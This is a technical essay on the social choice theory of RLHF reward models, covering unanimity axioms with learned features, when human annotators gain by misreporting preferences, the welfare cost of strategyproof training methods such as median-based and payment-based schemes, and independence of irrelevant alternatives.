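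Every theorem so far assumes fixed features, but developers usually train a reward model's whole network, so the features change along with the final layer. This weakens the impossibility results considerably, because training could find features with which the best linear reward respects all unanimous preferences in the data. The theorems don't establish how often training fails to find such features. They still apply to the final layer once the features have settled. If that layer minimises the loss for those features, the possible rankings are limited in the same way, and long and frequent differences have the same influence on the result.

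Richer features might have a drawback of their own. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is the model's BT loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor of the pooled choices could reach. Embedding loss arises when the features are too coarse to distinguish responses that people judge differently. Agreement cost arises when no single reward fits the preferences that the features do capture, for instance because those preferences form a cycle.

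Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of choices favour the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so the cycle averages to an even split on every pair and all the excess loss is embedding loss. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but no reward fits the cycle, so all the excess loss is agreement cost.

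As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose in experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation is not always the best.

The division into two parts is exact, but this conclusion needs a qualification. In the cycle example, with either set of features, the best reward gives all three responses the same score and the excess loss is 0.057 per pair. More generally, if a richer representation only adds features to a coarser one, every reward that was available before is still available, so the lowest attainable loss can't rise. If the measured total does rise, something else must be the cause, such as how well training fitted the reward. Coarse features also hide a majority cycle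 without removing the disagreement behind it.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training the features and the reward together will not reliably find the best balance. In their model, each round multiplies the probability of every response by exp(β r) before the next round of training, and the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have equal rewards. This is a reason to be cautious about repeating RLHF without anything to keep the policy near a base model, but it has little bearing on a network that trains once on a fixed set of comparisons.

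It is therefore still unknown whether PO holds when the features are trained. A network with enough capacity can respect all the unanimous preferences it was trained on. Nothing guarantees that it will also do so for new responses, but no one has proved that large networks fail to, so a developer would have to measure violations on unanimous pairs held back from training.

### How often everyone agrees

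*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* acknowledges in a footnote that unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. If 95% of a population prefers one response to another, five randomly chosen annotators all share that preference 77% of the time, and 40 do so 13% of the time. With a thousand annotators, a few accidental clicks are enough to leave almost every pair unconstrained by PO.

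In small groups, PO still applies to many pairs. The percentages in the deliberation results imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs were unanimous among the five people who ranked them, compared with 6% if everyone had ranked at random. But five people's agreement is weak evidence that a whole population agrees. With many annotators, the axiom would have to allow a little dissent to be useful.

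An axiom between PO and PMC could require the ranking to respect every preference that nearly all voters share. In a majority cycle of k responses, each voter can agree with at most k − 1 of the k majorities, so at least one majority includes no more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. Among nine responses, preferences shared by more than eight ninths of the voters therefore cannot form a cycle, and some ranking always respects them all. This weaker form of unanimity would apply even if a few annotators were careless or contrary. A linear reward may still be unable to produce the ranking, because different voters may dissent on different pairs, leaving no single voter whose weights respect every near-unanimous preference.

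## Whether a score output weakens the incentive to misreport

Unanimity and majority consistency require a reward to respect what annotators report, so they offer no protection if the reports are false. An annotator who understands the aggregation may get a better outcome by misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the other annotators report. Dai and Fleisig think strategyproofness matters less for reward models, because there are so many alternatives and the output is a score.

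### What an annotator wants from a score function

The definition ranks outcomes by how much an annotator likes them, so we have to specify what an annotator wants. A voter in an election wants a good winner, but an annotator might want the learned reward to be close to their own, or the trained policy to give answers they like. A misreport that helps with one of these aims can hurt the other.

In the earlier example with five colour voters, two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. One of the blue supporters values blue at 2, red at 1 and green at 0, but reports blue, green, red. This changes the Borda points from 7 to 6 for red and from 2 to 3 for green, and leaves blue at 6. With honest reports, the Bradley-Terry (BT) fit puts red 1.55 points and blue 1.24 points above green. With the misreport, it puts both 0.85 points above green. The misreport brings the fitted gaps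 closer to the voter's own, reducing the sum of squared errors over the three pairs from 2.58 to 2.35. But with a uniform base model and β = 1, it lowers the resulting policy's average value to this voter from 1.27 to 1.24.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that labelers care about the final policy. They argue that this is more realistic than assuming, as some earlier work does, that labelers want to influence the estimated reward. Their assumption is also better for judging Dai and Fleisig's claim, because people interact with the policy and never see the scores.

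Under their definition, a labeler misreports by answering as if they had a different reward function, so exaggeration counts as misreporting. For example, a labeler whose mild preference for short answers would lead them to pick the shorter one 60% of the time misreports if they pick it every time.

### What Gibbard's theorems cover

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem (Gibbard 1973; Satterthwaite 1975), dictatorships are the only strategyproof deterministic rules that let three or more alternatives win. A score function does not pick a winner, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

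A policy is a lottery over responses, and in 1977 Gibbard studied voting rules that output lotteries. He assumed that voters submit rankings of the alternatives and compare lotteries by expected utility, and proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or choose between two alternatives fixed in advance. If the rule must also give no probability to an alternative that everyone likes less than some other, the only option left is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and returns that voter's favourite.

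Choosing a lottery instead of a single winner therefore allows some strategyproof rules that are not dictatorships, but not many. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 1977 result allows voters to have any preferences over the outcomes. When utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, a wider class of rules is strategyproof.

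Under both theorems, a rule fails if one voter on one profile could gain by lying, however rare such profiles are and however small the gain. The theorems therefore can't settle whether the problem is "pressing" (Dai and Fleisig's word), which depends on how much an annotator could gain, how easily, and whether annotators care.

### Very many alternatives

Dai and Fleisig don't explain why a large number of alternatives should help. The theorems don't support the idea, since their results are the same for three alternatives as for any larger number. Dai and Fleisig most likely reason that if an annotator judges fifty pairs out of an endless supply of possible responses, a few false answers should hardly matter.

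This would be right if every response had its own score, because a label would then leave the scores of uncompared responses unchanged. But a reward model's parameters are shared, so each label also affects the scores of responses nobody has compared. Suppose the reward is a single weight θ times the number of worked examples in a response. Forty annotators each judge 50 pairs, and the responses in every pair differ by one worked example. The choices of 39 annotators split evenly, 975 to 975. The last annotator mildly likes examples and would honestly pick the response with more of them 30 times out of 50, which gives a BT fit of θ = ln(1005/995), or about 0.01. If this annotator instead picks that response all 50 times, θ rises to about 0.05.

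That change affects every response to every prompt. For two unseen responses that differ by ten worked examples, the reward gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of the one with more examples by 149 instead of 2.7. This calculation depends only on the annotator's share of the labels and the number of parameters the labels have to determine, not on the number of possible responses.

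Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a more extreme case for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. One labeler, who strongly disagrees with the rest, can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature that no labeler cares about. This is a worst case for one algorithm and doesn't carry over to ordinary BT training, but an unlimited supply of responses doesn't prevent it either.

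Having many alternatives does make some lies harder to plan. The blue supporter has to know that red is the main rival and has to be asked about red and green. An RLHF annotator does not choose the pairs and can rarely guess how a false answer about one pair will generalise. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who know little about others' preferences, or about the rule, may have less incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on such ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. Exaggeration needs hardly any of this knowledge, since an annotator who likes worked examples only has to know their own preference to exaggerate it.

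### A score instead of a winner

In an election, a lie helps only if it changes the winner, which is the main reason a single dishonest voter usually achieves nothing. When the output is a score, every report shifts the fitted scores a little, so an annotator doesn't need to be pivotal for a lie to help.

Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from the Borda result that annotators have an incentive to misreport, citing the well-known fact that voters can manipulate the Borda count. But that fact is about elections in which the highest total wins. To answer Dai and Fleisig, we also have to work out how a false report affects the policy.

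In the colour example, put the blue supporter's value for blue at 1 and for green at 0, and let u be the value of red, somewhere in between. The false ranking blue, green, red changes the policy as follows, with a uniform base model:

| β | Honest policy (red, blue, green) | Policy after the lie | The lie pays if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 41%, 41%, 18% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 63%, 34%, 3% | 46%, 46%, 8% | 0.68 |
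| 5 | 82%, 18%, 0.04% | 49.6%, 49.6%, 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 95%, 5%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0.01% | 0.9998 |

At β = 1, the lie lowers red's probability by 10.1 points. Only 3.4 of those points go to blue, and the other 6.7 go to green, the colour this voter likes least. The lie therefore benefits only a voter who values red at less than about a third of blue. When β is below about 0.2, the lie makes blue less likely too, so it never benefits the voter.

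Some of the remaining voters can gain from a different lie. At β = 1, a blue supporter who values red above about 0.90 does better by ranking red first. This lowers blue's probability by 13 percentage points, but it raises red's by 14 and reduces green's from 10.9% to 9.4%. Blue supporters whose value for red lies between the two thresholds can't do better than ranking truthfully.

The incentive to lie also depends on what the other blue supporters do. If one of them is already lying at β = 1, a second gains by lying too only if red is worth less than 0.17. A third lie would only move probability from red to green, without helping blue.

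As β grows, the threshold approaches 1 and the lie benefits every blue supporter. Green's share becomes negligible whatever its score, so praising green insincerely is no longer risky. The lie affects only how often the policy answers blue instead of red, much as it would in an election between the two.

### How optimisation brings the winner back

The same fitted scores can be harmless if the developer draws two of the three colours at random and answers with one of them, with the probabilities the BT model predicts for that pair. Because each colour's predicted wins equal its actual wins, the honest reports give red 7/15 of the answers, blue 6/15 and green 2/15, in proportion to their Borda points. After the lie, the shares are 6/15, 6/15 and 3/15. Blue's share is unchanged and green gains at red's expense, so every blue supporter is worse off for having lied.

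This holds for any profile of rankings, provided each response has its own score and every pair is compared equally often. Each response is then given as often as it would be if the developer drew a pair and an annotator at random and gave the response that annotator prefers. An annotator who might be drawn can only lose by naming the response they like less. In Gibbard's terms, the procedure is a mixture of rules that each depend on one voter and choose between two fixed alternatives.

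Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result for linear rewards. They consider a model that picks each of two options with its fitted BT probability, on questions distributed like the training comparisons. Pooled RLHF then gives each person the same expected welfare as asking a randomly drawn labeler, and it is strategyproof if labelers answer without noise. This is stronger support for Dai and Fleisig than anything in their own paper, because it shows that fitting scores to pooled labels need not reward lying.

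But chatbots don't work this way. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards the highest-scoring of all the responses the model could write. When β is large, the policy can concentrate on a few of them, which Halpern and colleagues call "preference collapse". Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that RLHF gives almost all the probability to the top-scoring option, which they note requires a negligible penalty for moving away from the base model.

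Policy optimisation therefore restores something like a single winner for each prompt, and with it much of the incentive to misreport that Dai and Fleisig expected a score to remove. How much of that incentive returns depends on β. A developer who wants honest reports has a reason to optimise gently, besides the usual worry about errors in the reward.

### One annotator among thousands

The colour example has five voters, so each has far more influence than a typical annotator. Suppose 5,000 people vote in the same proportions. Red then leads blue by 1,000 Borda points, and a single liar would not change the winner of an election. In RLHF, the lie is certain to have an effect, but a tiny one. At β = 1, it gives blue about 5 more answers in every 100,000 and red about 11 fewer. At β = 10, blue gains about 15 and red loses about as many.

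At much higher β, the policy outputs red almost every time, and one lie again has almost no effect unless the two colours are nearly tied, in which case it can determine most of the answers. A strongly optimised policy therefore resembles an election, where one vote rarely changes the result but has a large effect when it does.

Small gains may still matter to people who care about the outcome, because a false label takes no more effort than an honest one. Most people, though, wouldn't think about misreporting for a gain of a few answers in 100,000. Dai and Fleisig's intuition is therefore sound for a large pool, but the protection comes from the number of annotators, and an election with as many voters would have it too.

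For the 10% figure in their footnote, Dai and Fleisig cite *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies participants on a digital platform, not evaluators of responses. The participants pool their data, and a collective instructs them how to modify it so that the firm's learning algorithm does what the collective wants. A summary on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* page describes experiments with language models on freelancers' resumes, in which the collective's success grew rapidly with the share of workers taking part.

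Hardt and colleagues also conclude that collectives of "exceedingly small fractional size can exert significant control" over a platform's algorithm. A 10% threshold may describe some of their cases, but the paper as a whole is poor support for the idea that small groups are harmless. Even a 10% threshold would not be reassuring in a small pool, since 10% of the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT is four people.

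The percentage of voters who must lie to change the result can't be the same for every question, because it depends on the size of the lead. With 5,000 colour voters and red ahead by 1,000 points, 1,001 blue supporters, about a fifth of the electorate, must lie before blue's reward passes red's. If red led by 10 points, 11 would be enough.

*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) reports that later studies of collective action highlight free-riding, the temptation to let others do the work, and find that success depends on properties of the learning algorithm. Free-riding should also limit misreporting by groups of annotators, since each member gains from the others' lies whether or not they join in. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models several groups acting at once and finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree. Rival groups of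 annotators might partly cancel each other out, but this is a guess, because neither paper is about preference labels.

A strategyproof rule can still let ten people gain by lying together. Ruling that out takes a stronger axiom, usually called group strategyproofness.

### Who has a reason to lie

Many false labels are not strategic. Annotators click the wrong button when tired or misread the instructions, and a saboteur who wants a bad model would mislabel under any rule. A strategic annotator has real preferences about the policy and lies only when lying helps satisfy them, so changing the rule can change what they report. Research on corrupted training data examines how much a given share of altered labels can change a model, whatever the motive.

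The labels alone don't show whether an annotator is lying, because an honest person could also rank the options blue, green, red. More data from the same people will average out random mistakes, but not a lie that an annotator repeats every time or a bias that many annotators share.

Paid annotators have the weakest motive to misreport in order to influence the model. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where developers have found evaluators. These workers may never use the finished model, and their pay normally doesn't depend on how it behaves. Workers paid per comparison gain by working fast, and those checked for agreement with other annotators gain by guessing the others' answers. Both incentives may lead to untruthful labels, but a strategyproof rule would not remove them, because they come from the payment scheme, not the policy.

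Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete directions and cognitive biases may be more common than strategic behaviour. For hired annotators, this is a better reason to worry less about strategic misreporting than either the number of alternatives or the form of the output. But Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine labelers who misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, and a hired annotator with strong political views might well do so when a prompt touches on those views.

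Users who rate a chatbot's answers have more at stake, since they will go on using it. In the college-admissions example that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, a student who needs information about grants could mark down every answer that omits it, even where it would be out of place. Students who find the information slightly annoying could exaggerate just as easily. People can't exaggerate in a single comparison, which records only which answer they prefer, but they can over a long series of comparisons or on a rating scale. Businesses may have the strongest motive. A hotel chain could profit if a chatbot recommended its rooms, and it could open many accounts to favor answers that do so.

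The incentive to misreport mostly disappears if each user's feedback affects only the answers that user gets. Users then have nobody to outvote, and a false report just makes their own assistant worse.

Neither of Dai and Fleisig's two reasons applies to public consultations, so strategyproofness matters as much there as in any other election. Conitzer and colleagues discuss one example, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public contribute to the written principles that guide a model. Participants are likely to care about the result, and campaign groups can tell their supporters how to vote. The alternatives are a limited list of statements, each of which is either included in the document or left out.

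## What strategyproof RLHF costs

When annotators have a stake in the result, a developer could look for a training method that gives them no reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such a method can lose nearly all the welfare a model could have provided. They also propose a method that protects less against lying but loses much less welfare, under strong assumptions.

Their setting has k labelers, each with a linear reward function whose weights are private. The developer knows who made each comparison. Each labeler judges n pairs chosen in advance, with Bradley-Terry (BT) noise, and wants the final policy to have a high expected reward under their own weights.

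A method is strategyproof here if a labeler can never raise their expected reward by lying, and ε-strategyproof if lying can raise it by at most ε. Welfare is the average of the k labelers' expected rewards. A policy's suboptimality is the best attainable welfare minus its own, and its approximation ratio is its welfare divided by the best attainable welfare. The objective has no penalty for diverging from the base model, so the best policy gives the response with the highest average reward.

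### One labeler against ten

Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method, maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. With unlimited data, it maximises the average of whatever rewards the labelers report. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise it with an example, given here in a numerical version. Ten labelers put a weight of 0.1 on the first of three features and care about nothing else. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature. Nobody cares about the third.

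| Response | Features | Total reward to the ten | Eleventh's true reward | Eleventh's claimed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9999, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| b | (0, 0.01, 0.99995) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

When all labelers report honestly, a wins easily. If the eleventh labeler falsely claims to care only about the third feature, b wins by 0.00005. The lying labeler gains 0.01, and everyone else loses everything. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can bring the overall loss as close to total as one likes.

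The published proof sums rewards here, but the paper defines welfare as an average, so the absolute loss is only 1/k of the stated figure. In the table, average welfare falls from 0.091 to 0.001. The example also needs ten labelers who each care a tenth as much as the liar claims to. If each of them put a weight of 1 on the first feature, the total for a would be about 10, and the liar could not change the result with any claim of the permitted size.

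### Why full protection is expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where a labeler's favourite response is worth 1, and an approximation ratio of at most 1/k. With ten labelers, there are cases in which the method achieves at most a tenth of the possible welfare, however much data it has.

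The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. There is one prompt, and each response has its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. A labeler's favourite is worth 1, the second choice slightly less, and everything else almost nothing. A strategyproof method that always outputs a single response is then a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule either is a dictatorship or always chooses from a fixed pair of responses.

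Both kinds of rule can produce low welfare. Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The dictator's choice gives an average reward of 1/k, whereas b would give almost 1. If only two responses can ever win, all the labelers may rank both near the bottom, and welfare is then close to zero.

The paper's main text cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for the claim that every strategyproof rule is "dictatorial or a duple", where a duple chooses from a fixed pair of alternatives. That theorem is sufficient for policies that always give one response. For policies that randomise, the claim requires one of Gibbard's later theorems about lotteries, and the appendix cites his 1978 paper.

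Gibbard's 1977 theorem on lotteries would not complete the proof as written, because it also allows rules that depend on one ballot without being dictatorships. One such rule draws a labeler at random and then picks one of that labeler's top two responses by a coin toss. No labeler can gain by lying under this rule. In the paper's hard case for random policies, every labeler has a different favourite but the same, almost equally good, second choice. With ten labelers, the rule achieves a welfare of about 0.55 in this case, well above the supposed limit of 0.1. The argument can be repaired with a harder case, in which every labeler has a long list of almost equally good favourites that includes the shared response. No rule can give a high probability to every place on a long list, so some arrangement of the lists gives the shared response a low probability.

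More seriously, the 1977 theorem covers only voters who submit rankings. RLHF labelers also reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another, and a policy can depend on that strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the full classification of strategyproof lotteries for voters with expected utilities a long-standing open problem. The bound therefore holds for policies that always give one response, but proving it for random policies would require a theorem that also covers reported preference strength.

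If no reward is negative, 1/k is the best ratio possible in general, and random dictatorship achieves it. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, which is worth at least as much to them as anything the best policy offers. Yet Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. The results are compatible because Wojtowicz and colleagues assign zero welfare to a coin toss between two options, so people can have negative welfare. Any ratio of welfares depends on where the reward's zero point is set, which comparisons never determine. Suboptimality is a difference between welfares, so it doesn't depend on the zero point.

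### Replacing the mean with a median

Suppose five labelers put weights of −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on length, where a positive weight means liking long answers. The mean is 0.06 and the median is 0.1, so a policy that follows either one writes long answers. If the first labeler claims a weight of −2, the mean drops to −0.26 and a policy that follows it switches to short answers. The median stays at 0.1 because the labeler was already below it. This labeler can move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.1, which would raise it further from the weight they want.

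Kleine Buening and colleagues build this idea into an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate:

1. Fit a BT reward to each labeler's comparisons separately. This gives an estimate of that labeler's weights.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains the weights that are reasonably compatible with the labeler's answers. The set is wide in directions that the comparisons rarely tested.
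3. Choose one weight vector from each labeler's set and take the median feature by feature. Doing this for every combination of choices gives a set of possible medians.
4. Give each policy the lowest expected reward it gets from any of those medians, and return the policy for which this figure is highest.

The algorithm also assumes that the average feature values policies can achieve fill a hyperrectangle (a box in d dimensions), so a policy can set each feature's average without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so with exact weights and an odd number of labelers, the method is a majority vote on each feature.

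Without the box, a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose an answer has room for worked examples or caveats but not both, and three labelers give these weights of (1, 0.5), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.4). The medians are 0.6 for examples and 0.5 for caveats, so the policy provides examples. If the second labeler claims to value examples at only 0.3, the median for examples falls to 0.3 and the policy switches to caveats, which this labeler prefers. Real responses involve many such trade-offs, such as the one between brevity and completeness.

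The usual penalty for leaving the base model also gives labelers a reason to exaggerate again, because the policy then depends on the size of the median as well as its sign. Suppose the five labelers above compare two answers whose lengths differ by one unit, the base model is uniform, and probabilities are proportional to exp(β r) at β = 10. With honest reports, the long answer scores 0.1 points higher, so it appears σ(10 × 0.1) = 73% of the time. If the labeler with a weight of 0.1 claims 0.6, the median rises to 0.3 and the long answer appears σ(10 × 0.3) = 95% of the time, which is what that labeler wants. The guarantee therefore does not hold under the standard RLHF objective. Counting only the sign of each labeler's weight would remove the incentive in this example.

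### How much data the guarantees need

Even with the box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Labeler i can gain at most κ_i√(d/n) by lying, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The coverage coefficient κ_i is large if some policy depends on combinations of features that the labeler's comparisons rarely tested. The guarantee requires good coverage of every policy, not just the best one as is usual when learning from fixed data, because a lie could lead the algorithm to any of them.

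Labelers still have some incentive to misreport their preferences because the estimates are noisy. A labeler who slightly prefers long answers may exaggerate that preference so that random errors do not make the estimate negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration, which keeps the right sign, does not worsen their bound on welfare.

That bound says that suboptimality is at most of the order of

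√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also includes a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating everyone's weights. Because of the k in the second term, a developer who quadruples the number of labelers needs 16 times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant, or 64 times as many in total. With 40 labelers and 768 features, bringing k√(d/n) down to 0.1 would take about 123 million comparisons per labeler. The hidden constant makes matters worse, since it grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm might do far better in practice, but the preprint contains no experiments.

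The first term also relies on a lemma that is false in general. The lemma is that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers grows, which is true of symmetric populations but not of skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the best policy has a welfare of 0.34, while the policy chosen using the median has a welfare of −0.34. False claims of strong preference don't affect the median because it doesn't reflect strength of preference, so a majority with weak preferences overrides a minority with much more at stake.

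### The cost on real preferences

Worst cases don't show what a developer would typically lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate this for models that repeatedly choose between two options. They summarise a model by its impact, the average over all the questions it will face of

(difference in features between the options) × (probability of choosing the first option − 1/2).

A person's welfare is the sum of the entries in a model's impact vector, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The same vector can therefore be used to calculate anyone's gain or loss from their weights.

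In this setting, any "voting-by-issues" rule is provably strategyproof. Such a rule decides each question using only which side each person takes on it, and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win. Majority voting and random dictatorship are both examples. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because each question has only two possible answers, but it would apply to a chatbot that picks the best of many responses.

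They fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets and calculated how much welfare random dictatorship loses relative to the best attainable. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides, so 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
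| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

With the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, a loss of (k − 1)/k would be 99.96%. When everyone cares equally about a question and splits 80 to 20, random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 80% of the time and captures 60% of the possible gain over a coin toss. A margin of 0.60, as in that split, would therefore suggest a loss of 40%. The actual loss is smaller because these annotators agree more on questions where the average stakes are higher. Majority voting would lose nothing when everyone cares equally, but the paper gives no welfare figures for majority voting.

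In the same framework, if labelers in ordinary RLHF answer with BT noise and all judge the same mix of questions, a person always gains by answering as if their weights were larger, no matter how much they already exaggerate. If everyone exaggerates without limit, each person always picks the option they prefer, and pooled RLHF becomes random dictatorship. The losses in the table are then also the losses from universal exaggeration, measured against the best possible model rather than against honest RLHF.

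Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's influence by removing their data, retraining the model, and calculating how everyone else's welfare changes. They call this effect on others a participation externality. It is positive for people who like how the person's data change the model and negative for people who don't. When they required the model to keep everyone's welfare above a floor, a few people whose preferences made the floor hard to meet greatly reduced the welfare of all the others.

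These measurements are often unreliable. When the researchers estimated the externalities from two random halves of each person's comparisons, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, where people had answered hundreds of questions, but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine.

### Paying for honest reports

A developer who can charge money can also discourage lying with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose group A values long answers at 3, while groups B and C each value short answers at 2. Short answers win by 4 to 3. Without B, long answers would have won, giving A and C a total value of 3 instead of 2, so B pays 1. C pays 1 for the same reason. If A claims a value of 5, long answers win, but A must pay the 4 that B and C lose for an outcome worth only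 3 to A.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and wants its expected reward, minus its payment, to be high. The provider maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This is the standard RLHF objective, which the median algorithm does not cover.

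Reported rewards must be non-negative and either sum to one or have a maximum of one, so a group can't scale up all its rewards, but it can still exaggerate the differences between them. For example, a group whose true rewards for three responses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 could report 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, any group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can gain by misreporting in this way, whatever the others report. With VCG-style payments, honest reporting is always the best strategy.

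Two other 2024 papers, one by Park and colleagues and one by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken on online advertising, also use payments. All these mechanisms assume that participants weigh the model's behaviour against money. That assumption suits advertisers or hospitals sharing a bill, but in a public consultation, payments would give more influence to people who can afford to pay for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A VCG charge also depends on how much worse off one participant's data makes the others. The low correlations above suggest that many charges would be largely noise if a developer had to infer this from a few dozen comparisons per person.

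### Rewarding accuracy over time

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) changes how much each labeler's opinion counts instead of using money. In every round, labelers report the probability that one response is better than another. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which response was better. The system multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α is a small step size.

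Labelers scored by squared error minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. For example, a labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when reporting 1. Over T rounds, the system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most the order of √T, so the average excess per round goes to zero as T grows, which need not happen if all labelers are weighted equally.

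Hao and Duan also prove that a median is not truthful when labelers want the system to give weight to their reports. Such labelers all try to submit the middle value, whatever they believe. This result doesn't contradict the case for the median algorithm, which assumes that labelers have a different goal. The reweighting scheme has a similar weakness. The proof that it is truthful assumes that labelers want a large absolute weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total. A labeler who wants a larger share can gain slightly by moving reports towards 0.5, which reduces the loss from a bad round.

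The simulations used real Reddit posts but randomly generated labeler preferences and correct answers. They illustrate the theorem but do not test how people would respond to the scheme.

The scheme also requires questions to have correct answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of the population. Reweighting suits annotators who provide evidence. If they instead represent a divided public, the scheme gradually removes the influence of anyone whose tastes differ from those of most customers.

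*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction for cases where annotators' reports can't be checked against an observable answer. Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's, which gives them a reason to report what they think. However, an annotator who cares more about the policy than about the fee can still lie.

All these methods assume that people have a definite preference or belief to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that annotators often have no opinion or make one up on the spot. In its analysis of two RLHF datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. An annotator without a preference has nothing to misreport, so a strategyproof rule doesn't make their answers more informative.

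## Independence: what adding another response should change

Even when every annotator answers honestly, the rewards depend on which responses the developer asks about. In the colour example, three voters rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. If the developer collects only comparisons of red with blue, BT training puts blue 0.41 points ahead. Adding comparisons with green puts red 0.31 points ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. With a uniform base model and β = 10, adding green reduces blue's share of the answers from 98% to about 5%.

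### Two meanings of independence

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Strictly, it compares two profiles over the same alternatives, and BT training fails this version too. If two of the three blue supporters move green above red, the Borda points become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green. Blue overtakes red, although every voter still orders those two as before. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) describes a counterpart for rules that name one winner, called independence of losers, which requires that removing a losing candidate not change the outcome. BT training also fails this axiom in the colour example, because green comes last and removing it changes which colour comes first.

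IIA is also the name of a separate assumption about how people choose. Under this assumption, the ratio between the probabilities of picking a and picking b doesn't depend on the other options. The usual extension of the BT model from pairs to longer lists relies on it. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's preferences about text violate this assumption, and that standard methods can fail badly when each query shows four responses instead of two.

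If half the annotators prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, they split evenly when comparing one of each. When they choose among one casual answer and two equally good formal ones, half pick the casual answer and a quarter pick each formal one. A model that assumes these choices satisfy IIA will then score the casual answer 0.69 points higher than either formal one. The BT model makes this assumption about people's choices, while BT training, as an aggregation rule, violates Arrow's IIA.

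### What Arrow's theorem rules out

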